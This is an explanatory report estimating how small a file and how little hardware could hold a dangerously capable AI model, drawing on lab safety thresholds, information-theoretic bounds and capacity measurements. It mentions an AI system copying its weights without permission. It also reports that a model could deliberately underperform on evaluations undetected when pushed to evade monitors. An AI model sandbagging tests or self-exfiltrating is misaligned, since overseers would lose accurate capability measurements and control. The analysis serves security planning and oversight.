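# How small a dangerously capable AI model can be made: estimating the minimum size and hardware

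## What "how small" means and how to state the question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. These programs now write software, operate other programs and answer technical questions, and their developers judge that the strongest could help someone cause serious harm. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The minimum-size question is how small a file could hold a capability of that kind and how little hardware could run the model.

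A security planner needs an estimate of the minimum size of a dangerously capable model to know how many gigabytes a thief would have to carry out of a data centre, or how many an AI system would have to send to copy itself without permission. A regulator needs the estimate to judge whether a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training computation will miss small but dangerous models. The estimate will have to be a range, and that range depends a good deal on how the question is worded, so the wording has to be settled first.

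### Parameters, bits and bytes

Nearly all of what a language model can do depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions are good. The code that multiplies and adds those numbers is short by comparison, and for many models it is public, so for most purposes anyone who has the weights has the model. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, put the models behind ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters or more in its explainer *Techniques to Make Large Language Models Smaller*, which cites sources up to 2023.

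A computer stores each parameter in some number of bits, and the size of the file follows directly:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 87.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is less than a film on DVD. "Bits per weight" here means the average over the whole file, including overhead. A format that spends 4 bits on each weight but adds a 16-bit scaling number for every 32 weights therefore uses 4.5 bits per weight. The extra half bit adds about 11 gigabytes to the 175-billion-parameter model.

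Engineers have three main ways to make the file smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes parts of the network when this does little harm to performance. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".

### File, memory and training computation

People also use "size" loosely for the memory a model needs while running and for the computation used to train it, but neither can be used in place of file size.

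A thief or a self-copying system has to move the model's file, and every parameter adds to its size, including those the model seldom uses. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If such a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for each token, its file is as large as that of any other 100-billion-parameter model, while the arithmetic for each token is closer to that of a 10-billion-parameter one.

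Running the model takes memory for the weights, plus working space that grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations the machine handles at once. A machine with too little memory can still run the model by reading weights from disk as it goes, but much more slowly, so a memory requirement is of little use unless it also specifies a speed. CSET treated a model as small if a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) could run it well, which typically meant fewer than 7 billion parameters but in some cases as many as 70 billion. The number of bits used to store each weight probably explains much of that range. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

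Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce the weights, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. By that rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and training the same design on ten trillion tokens takes ten times as much. The two finished files are the same size, though the second model will normally be better. The developer also does this computation only once, and someone who copies the finished file does none of it. A legal threshold set in FLOP therefore measures something quite different from the file size that a guard at the network boundary has to watch.

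### Why the answer is a range

If a model in a 4-gigabyte file passes a fixed test, the minimum size for that test is 4 gigabytes or less, and no later discovery can raise this upper limit. The demonstrated size is the size of the smallest model shown to pass, and it is the lowest upper limit established so far.

A lower limit, meaning a size below which the stated capability cannot exist, is much harder to establish because it has to cover every possible file below that size, including files that nobody yet knows how to make. A mathematical proof can do this for some capabilities. Otherwise, the limit can rest on a measured regularity, such as a maximum number of facts per parameter that holds across many models and training methods. A proof holds for good if its assumptions do, but a new training method could break a measured regularity, so anyone who quotes a lower limit should state which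 kind of support it has.

Failed attempts at compression establish neither limit. If an engineer compresses a 100-gigabyte model to 5 gigabytes and the result fails the test, the engineer has learned only that this method does not work on this model at this level of effort. Another method might work, and so might a 5-gigabyte model trained from scratch. An earlier supposed limit on quantization reflected the methods of its time. CSET described 2 bits per weight as "the extreme lower bound", which was a reasonable account of expert opinion then, but researchers have since trained usable language models that store fewer than 2 bits per weight.

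A defender cannot safely assume that an attacker would need a model larger than the demonstrated size, since a model of that size already exists. Only the floor justifies ruling out a model as too small to be dangerous. The gap between the two sizes may be very wide, and the true minimum need not be near the middle of it.

### What an estimate has to state

A railway timetable makes a convenient harmless example. Let the capability be answering passengers' questions about the trains of one country, which runs 20,000 trains a day with ten stops each. That makes 200,000 times. Each falls on one of the 1,440 minutes in a day, and it takes about 10.5 bits to pick out one minute from 1,440. If the times followed no pattern, a model that had to recite every one of them from its weights would need at least 2.1 million bits, or some 260 kilobytes, for the times alone. (Real trains tend to leave at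 the same minutes past each hour, and such patterns lower the figure.)

If the model can look up the timetable in a database, its weights no longer need to store those 260 kilobytes. They only need to let it understand a question, find the right entry and copy it out. The passenger sees no difference and the minimum file is smaller, but that file no longer provides the capability alone, because it depends on a connection that somebody could cut. An estimate therefore has to state whether "the model" includes access to the internet, a database or other tools.

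The test matters just as much. A pass mark of 95 correct answers out of 100 is a far weaker requirement if the questions cover only the ten busiest stations rather than every station, since a model could then pass with a small fraction of the timetable. The time allowed also matters. Planning a journey with three changes takes some searching, so a small model allowed ten minutes to try routes and check its answers may match a larger one that has to reply at once.

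The estimate also depends on whether the model is retrained. A general-purpose model whose training text contained no timetable will fail the closed-book test, but the same model, with the same number of parameters, may pass after fine-tuning (further training on a modest set of examples). So an estimate for a model as its developer released it can differ widely from one for the same model after someone has worked on it for a week. The second estimate is the relevant one for stolen or openly published weights. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues for securing weights partly because whoever obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards added in training.

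The minimum size probably depends most on how broad the dangerous capability is. CSET observed that models with wide general knowledge need many parameters to hold it, and that a model for one task may need fewer. If the capability is a narrow skill that can be separated from everything else the model knows, the minimum could be very small. If it depends on planning, correcting mistakes and broad background knowledge, it may require most of the general model. CSET also noted that researchers were still working out how much of a teacher model's generality a distilled student retains, so a student that matches its teacher on one task may not match it on others.

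Fully specified, the question about trains might read, "What is the smallest file that lets a model answer 95 of 100 unseen questions about all stations, at one minute per question, after at most 100 GPU-hours of retraining and without any outside connection?" The wording is clumsy, but two people who work on the question separately will be estimating the same thing.

### What laboratories count as dangerous

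For harmful capabilities, the closest thing to an agreed starting point is the safety frameworks that AI developers publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with such frameworks and finds that they share the idea of a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections.

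Two of the three best-known safety frameworks were updated in 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The third, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is older. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document because its models were reaching the thresholds in it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

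| | Biology and chemistry | Cyber operations | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating them end to end against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal. | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: fully automated research, for example a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. |
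| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Nuclear and radiological threats fall under the same heading. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. A higher level: can fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at comparable cost. |
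| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. A separate threshold: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. | No separate row in the threshold table. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. |

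OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

None of these thresholds is stated in parameters or gigabytes, but they do set some of the conditions in the timetable example. OpenAI's lower biology threshold specifies the user, a novice with relevant basic training, and the baseline, the tools available in 2021. Its explanation of Astra's Critical cyber rating includes the words "with the right tools and access", so the rating applies to the model together with its tools and access. Google defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. This is the closest of these definitions to a minimum size, but it leaves open how many parameters those capabilities require.

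The AI-research column raises a further difficulty. Google expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into a company's workflows than from any single model, and gives this as a reason against the most costly security measures at that level. If Google is right, a stolen file would carry only part of the capability. Anthropic's and Google's automation thresholds also include a cost condition, and replacing a whole research staff presumably means running many copies at once. That would require far more hardware without making the file any larger, so under the same threshold, a small minimum file size would not imply a small hardware minimum.

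The thresholds also have no set passing score. Anthropic states that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. In a February 2026 entry in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out its AI-research threshold for new models was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. On August 7, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It concluded that the model had reached that level only after further evaluations. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra gives no parameter count, so even this clear case of a dangerous capability does not provide a model size at which the capability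 has been demonstrated.

### Benchmarks as stand-ins

To measure how ability changes with model size without building something harmful, researchers have to use harmless benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. They then infer a broader ability from the score, and the dangerous ability from the broader one, and either inference can be wrong.

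It fails most easily for small models. Consider a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The answer key takes two bits per question, so a 250-byte file is enough for a perfect score if the questions always come in the same order. No developer ships an answer key, but milder versions of this happen easily. Test questions circulate on the web and end up in training text. Developers can also train a small model on many exercises that resemble the benchmark, and they have a commercial reason to, because they use benchmark scores to compete for attention for their small models. The resulting model can match a general model's score with only a narrow skill, which fits into fewer parameters, as CSET's point about breadth implies. The score does not show that the other abilities are missing. A large model can also gain from these exercises, but it has more room to keep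 its other abilities.

Tuning a small model to a benchmark makes the demonstrated size too low for the ability the benchmark was supposed to represent, even though it is correct for the benchmark itself. The usual check is to write new questions after training has finished and give them to both the small model and a larger one with the same published score. If the small model's score drops more, a good part of its original score probably came from tuning.

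Testers also commonly make the opposite error, failing to bring out an ability that a model has. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Google aims to test its models with extra computation at answering time and with scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. A newer worry is that models may underperform deliberately. OpenAI reported that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade its monitors, could do worse on evaluations on purpose without being detected, though OpenAI has so far seen this largely under instruction. An estimator who records a failed test as a missing ability will set the demonstrated size too high, which is more dangerous for someone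 guarding weights than setting it too low.

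## What can be proved about minimum size

The simplest way to prove a floor is to count all the possible files of a given size.

### The counting bound

A model with W parameters at b bits each takes up bW bits, and there are 2^(bW) ways to fill that many bits. If the code that runs the weights stays the same, each way of filling them produces one behaviour, so the design allows at most 2^(bW) behaviours. Suppose the task is to store a table of facts, and any of M possible tables might turn out to be the right one. A design that can store any of them needs a different setting of the weights for each, so 2^(bW) must be at least M. Taking logarithms gives the counting bound:

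bW ≥ log₂ M

For a million questions with a thousand possible answers each, M is 1,000 to the power of one million. Each question contributes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, so the weights need about ten million bits. That is 1.25 megabytes, or 2.5 million parameters at 4 bits per weight. The 260 kilobytes for the railway timetable came from the same calculation. The proof doesn't depend on the training method or the computing time, so no improvement in either can lower the bound.

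Lowering the pass mark reduces the minimum size less than one might expect. If the model may get 5% of the answers wrong, one setting of the weights can serve for many similar tables, which lowers the minimum to about 9.2 million bits. A model that may get half the answers wrong still needs about 4 million bits.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove a version of the bound for neural networks. They treat a set of facts as a map from keys (such as countries) to values (such as capitals). If the number of bits per parameter is constant, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of keys times the logarithm of the number of possible values. They also construct multilayer perceptrons, the layers where language models seem to hold most of their facts, by setting the weights with a formula instead of training them. With W parameters, these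 layers hold a number of facts proportional to W / log W, provided that the vectors representing keys and values spread evenly in all directions. No design can achieve a better growth rate when there are as many possible values as facts.

Growth rates leave out constant factors, which can be large. An earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the paper's best construction to hold the same facts. The counting bound is therefore a safe lower limit, but the true minimum may be higher, and only measurement can show how many bits a parameter holds in a trained model.

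The bound also assumes that the table could have been any of the M. A multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, and an arbitrary table of that size would need about 20 million bits, yet one line of code produces every entry. Such tables are extremely rare. There are fewer than M/2^k programs that are more than k bits shorter than log₂ M, so fewer than one table in 2^k can be produced by a program that short. For programs more than ten bytes shorter, the fraction is below one in 10²⁴. However, the tables people care about are not a random sample, and they may contain patterns that nobody has noticed.

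For one particular table, the relevant quantity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator from one language to the other.

### Legg's theorems on prediction

A language model has to continue texts it has never seen, which takes more than reciting a table. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how complex a program must be to predict well in general. His setting is deliberately generous to the predictor, a program that reads the first part of a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next bit. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Each sequence can be generated by some program, and its complexity is the length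 of the shortest such program.

Legg first shows that every predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong (Lemma 3.3). Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping its guesses in a short loop, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. For a 3.5-gigabyte language model that always picks its most likely answer, such a sequence can be described in 3.5 gigabytes plus a few lines of code. If the predictor guesses randomly, the loop can choose whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor is right at most half the time on average.

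The main result, Theorem 4.3, is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. This follows because every predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the one it fails on must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much below n. A program that can learn every pattern with a description of up to a gigabyte must therefore take up at least about a gigabyte itself, however much computation it has.

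The theorem is also nearly tight. Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, waits until that many have produced enough symbols, and predicts from one whose output matches the data so far.

This lower bound is real, but it applies to predicting everything, which a harmful task does not require. The sequence that defeats a predictor is designed against that particular predictor, and a model can fail on it and still plan train journeys just as well. Legg's Lemma 3.2 shows that a sequence can be far more complex than a predictor that learns it. For example, no short program generates a random string of a billion bits followed by zeros forever, but a program that always guesses zero learns this sequence,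 since it makes no mistakes after the first billion bits. Similarly, a single small program can learn every sequence that repeats some string forever, however long the string, because it can read the string from the data.

So a predictor does not have to contain information that its input will supply. Any lower bound on a model's size therefore has to come from the information the model must contain before it receives the problem, not from the complexity of the world in which it acts.

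### Why a floor for one particular task resists proof

A planner usually wants a proof that no file smaller than, say, 100 megabytes can do a particular task. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that such proofs about Kolmogorov complexity are impossible beyond a modest size. For any consistent system of axioms, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific object has complexity greater than L.

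A program could search all possible proofs in order for one showing that some object has a complexity above a million bits, and print that object if it found one. The program would consist of the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million. Suppose these take 10,020 bits in total. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would print an object that no program of under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. The limit L is roughly the size of the axioms and the checker together, which for ordinary mathematics is probably a few kilobytes, far below any file size that matters here.

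Chaitin's theorem does not contradict the counting bound. Almost every table of a million facts needs about ten million bits, so a table filled in at random almost certainly does too. Chaitin's theorem only rules out proving this for that particular table. Near certainty is enough for a defender, but real facts are not random, so even near certainty is justified only to the extent that the facts are free of patterns.

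Legg used the same construction to show that, above some level of complexity, no proof can establish that a given program learns to predict every sequence up to that level, even if it does. He estimates this level to be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, and concludes that very general prediction algorithms will have to come mainly from experiment.

A limit on running time makes minimum program size computable in principle. To find out whether any program of up to 1,000 bits can print a given object within a billion steps, one could run every such program for a billion steps. However, there are about 10³⁰¹ of these programs, far too many to run in practice.

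### Tiny programs with impossible running times

Running time matters for a second reason. Without a limit on it, the minimum size for many skills is absurdly small.

Legg's results suggest this too. The individual sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute. One small fixed predictor can learn any sequence that some program generates in fewer than 2^n steps to reach the nth bit (Lemma 6.2). After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those whose output matches the data, and predicts the next bit from the first one that remains. After 100 bits of data, about a dozen typed characters, it needs some 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe.

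Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, does something similar for problems whose solutions a program can check. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length, and tests their outputs. If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, including checking, Levin's search solves it in about 2^L × t steps. The search program needs only the checker and a short loop. But if the shortest fast solver is 125 bytes (1,000 bits) long, the search is slower by a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

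Marcus Hutter's AIXItl extends the idea to an agent that acts over time. Before each action, it considers all programs of up to l bits that decide within t steps, and follows the one with the highest estimate of future reward that it can prove valid. The definition fits on a few pages, but each action takes about t × 2^l steps. Competing with one-gigabyte agents would require an l of eight billion.

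These programs are harmless, but they show that a lower bound on size alone will be nearly useless for a skill that consists of finding something checkable, such as a winning move or a valid proof, because a program of perhaps a few kilobytes can in principle do this by searching. A useful bound for such a skill must therefore limit size and time together, in the form "no file below this size can do the task within this many operations". Real models also trade size for time when they reason at length before answering, though to a much smaller extent. Searching cannot recover arbitrary facts, such as a railway timetable, because the program has nothing to check its guesses against, and the counting bound for facts holds however long the program runs.

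### What circuit theory can prove

Complexity theorists have a standard way of limiting size and time together. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one, and its size is the number of gates. A model's computation on inputs of a fixed length is a circuit with the weights built in. If each parameter costs at most g gates per token and the model processes T tokens, the circuit has about g × W × T gates, leaving aside the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. So if a task needs S gates, then

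W × T ≥ S / g

and a smaller model has to process more tokens to make up for it. A planner with a good value of S for a dangerous task would have just the kind of floor that the previous examples call for.

Few good values of S exist. Claude Shannon used another counting argument to show that almost all functions of n bits need circuits of about 2^n/n gates. However, *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) noted that the best lower bound for any explicit function, meaning one that somebody can point to, was barely above 3n. The record of about 3.1n still stood in April 2026, when Carmosino, Dang and Jackman described it in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*.

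The method behind these records is gate elimination. A proof of this kind fixes an input bit to 0 or 1, which makes some gates unnecessary, and shows that each such step can remove at least a certain number of gates. The method that led to the 2021 record cannot prove a bound of even 5n. *A (17/7 - o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, November 2026) applies gate elimination to 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all be met at once. Many timetabling and planning problems translate into 3-SAT. The paper assigns weights to the gates and shows that each step can lower the total by at least 14 units. An algebraic argument adds 3 units per input bit. At 7 units per gate, this makes 17/7, or about 2.4, gates per bit for large inputs, compared with about one gate per bit from the elementary bound. The paper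 also cites a 2026 result by Mishra and Santhanam that raises the record for an explicit function to nearly 4n.

For a prompt of 10,000 bits, or a paragraph or two of text, a bound of 4n is 40,000 gates. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes roughly 1,400 gates, so the bound is equivalent to fewer than thirty multiplications, while language models do billions for every token.

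AI systems have recently proved much stronger lower bounds. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Part of the proof concerns checking whether all the words in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to carry this part over to ordinary Boolean circuits. For a list of 2^w words of 2w bits each, the number of gates per input bit must exceed (w^η − 3)/4 once w is large enough, where η is a positive constant. Since w^η grows without limit, the number of gates required eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the number of input bits, which no earlier bound for an explicit function had shown in this general model.

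The proof gives no value for η, though. If η were 0.1, the formula would stay below zero until w passed 59,049, which would require a list of more than 2^59,049 words.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The conjecture concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in n but slower than an exponential. For n = 1,000 and c = 1, with natural logarithms, it is about 520,000 gates, fewer than the million numbers in the table.

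Matrix multiplication is closer to what language models do, and OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for it without unknown constants. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For n = 1,024, this is about 3 million, compared with 2.6 million from an older bound of 2.5n² and about 1.1 billion for the ordinary method. The bound limits computing time but has little bearing on file size, since a program of a few lines can multiply matrices of any size.

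Some restricted kinds of circuit have very strong lower bounds on their size. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) uses a lemma from OpenAI's October release of mathematics to derive a nearly exponential bound for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. The bound does not carry over to language models, even though they also have a fixed number of layers, because a neural network adds up many weighted inputs at every step and small circuits of this kind cannot.

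Filling the gap with hardness assumptions is risky, even when most experts believe them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly, from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the results on the permanent. A proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off, but by itself it would describe only what happens as inputs grow without limit. A planner would still need constants to convert it into gigabytes.

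### The human genome as evidence

People who suspect that very small systems could be very capable often point to the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each worth two bits because it is one of four letters, for a total of about 775 megabytes. This is enough to specify a creature that learns languages, mathematics and engineering, so they argue that a computer file of under a gigabyte could also specify general intelligence.

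The genome is an existence proof that a general learner can be described compactly before it has learned anything, and so it is evidence against the claim that such a description must take many gigabytes. The genome is not a complete description, because it needs a living cell to read it and the cell carries some information of its own. But much of the genome has little to do with the brain, so the description of the learner may be a good deal smaller than the whole genome.

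But the genome's 775 megabytes describe a newborn. An adult's abilities depend on twenty years of experience that the genome does not contain, so its size does not tell us how large a description of a trained adult must be. An adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, and recording even one bit for each would take about 12 terabytes. That figure is not a minimum either, since a much smaller description might do as well on any given task.

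In a language model, the counterpart of the genome is the code that sets up and trains the network, plus the seed for its random starting weights. Together they can take up well under a megabyte, which is even smaller than the genome. But the code produces a capable model only after months of training on trillions of tokens of text, just as a person needs years of childhood learning, so a thief who wants a model that works immediately has to take the weights.

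## How much knowledge the task needs and how much a parameter holds

The counting bound assumes that a file uses every one of its bits. Trained networks fall well short of that, so a measurement of how much knowledge a parameter holds in practice gives a higher floor:

number of parameters ≥ bits of knowledge the task needs ÷ bits of knowledge one parameter holds

If a task needs 10 million bits of knowledge and a parameter holds 2 bits, the model needs at least 5 million parameters. This minimum is based on a pattern measured in experiments and has not been proven. Researchers have measured how much a parameter holds fairly well, but how much knowledge a task needs is much harder to estimate.

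### Measurements with invented facts

Ordinary text is a poor basis for measuring capacity, because nobody can say how many bits of knowledge it contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented people, each with a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because every choice is random, the information content is known. Each person has 47.6 bits, about 16 of them from the birth date, and the name adds some more. Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into short biographies with varied sentences and used them to train models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch.

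They then calculated how much each model had learned from the probability it gave to the correct names and values. A half-learned fact counts in part, and the filler words around the facts do not count. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter across all sizes, and none held more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, the peak was about 1 bit. Network design made little difference after 1,000 presentations, and even models without multilayer perceptrons came close to 2 bits. The models could also use most of this knowledge. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

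Allen-Zhu and Li trained these models with 16-bit numbers. Converting the finished weights to 8 bits barely reduced their capacity, but converting them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Knowledge filled about an eighth of the 16-bit file, a quarter of the 8-bit file and a little over a sixth of the 4-bit file. A 4-bit model would therefore have needed a larger file than an 8-bit one to hold the same facts. The 0.7 figure comes from one software package that quantizes models after training, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need quantization during training.

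Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence 704. They measured how many bits were saved by using a trained model's predictions to encode the data. As they enlarged the data set, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

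A model can compress a text because it has memorized that text or because it has learned something general, such as English grammar or arithmetic, that helps with any text. Random sequences have no general patterns, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. For real text, Morris and colleagues subtracted the compression a reference model could achieve without having memorized the passage. They found that models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, memorization fell and the models began to learn reusable patterns instead.

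Differences in method probably account for much of the gap between 2 and 3.6, though neither team ran an experiment to explain it. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them and recognise the same fact in different wordings. Morris and colleagues counted everything in the data. Their models only had to continue fixed sequences, and were trained for much longer relative to the amount of data. About 36,000 sequences are enough to fill the largest model in their table of results, and a training run as long as theirs shows it each one about 57,000 times.

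For usable facts, 2 bits per parameter is the more realistic figure. A cautious estimate of the minimum size should use 3.6, since a higher capacity means a smaller model could be enough. Morris and colleagues noted that their measurement is only a lower limit on capacity, because ordinary training may not find the best possible weights. No training method can store more bits than the model file contains.

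### Two results that seem to allow much smaller models

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues at Purdue University reported what looks like a far higher capacity. They used random facts of the form "subject, relation, object", such as "Paris, capital of, France". For each of eleven data sets, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorize every fact. A network's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. They tuned the training settings extensively and showed each network every fact up to 40,000 times.

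The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. With N for the number of facts and ln for the natural logarithm, the best fit was

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A network with a width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts. It has 4,617 parameters by the usual convention, which leaves out the embedding table.

The counting bound shows that those parameters cannot hold all the facts. The largest data set has 16,640 possible objects, so each fact takes about 14 bits and all of them together take about 700,000. That would be 152 bits per parameter, but a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16. The rest of the information must be in the embedding table, which stores one list of numbers for every token. Every subject and object in this experiment is its own token, so the table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or about 316,000 parameters, which is 99% of the model. With the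 table included, Basareh and colleagues calculated 2.18 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The table's number of rows grows in proportion to N and its width with log N, so its size grows as N log N, as the counting bound requires.

In a further experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but shrank the table by cutting the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192, using fewer subjects and more relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. The models held about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one, counting all parameters. Real language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell out most names in several tokens, so they can't add a row to the table for every new fact. The logarithmic law for width is therefore no reason to expect smaller files.

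The study did find a saving, but it came from patterns in the data. If A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A, and a model that uses this rule has fewer facts to store. Networks trained on such data needed less width once there were 360 facts or more, but only after thorough tuning. The advantage disappeared with the lighter tuning common in earlier work, so measured capacity depends partly on how thoroughly the networks were tuned.

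The second result is a theorem. According to Basareh and colleagues, Takumi Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved in 2025 that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can memorize N facts with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million yes-or-no facts, that is about a thousand parameters. But if the facts are independent, they contain a million bits, so each parameter has to hold about a thousand bits. In general, √N parameters need about √N bits each, so using fewer parameters doesn't shrink the file below N bits, which is 125 kilobytes for a million facts.

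Trained networks do not seem to make this trade. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Readers can check other claims of extraordinary capacity against the same counting bound, as long as they include every parameter.

### Facts in released models

Synthetic experiments present every fact equally often, unlike the web. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures what released models can recall about the real world. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, published the paper in April 2026 and has since revised it. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal. A harder one asks when a particular university in Taiwan opened, and many of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-known computer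 scientist, along with a paper or colleague as evidence.

A question's tier depends on which of six reference models answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, because they would test reasoning instead of memory.

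He then tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, factual knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones. Among the 41 models of this kind, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters only 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same pattern in controlled experiments. Their model with 32 experts used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter.

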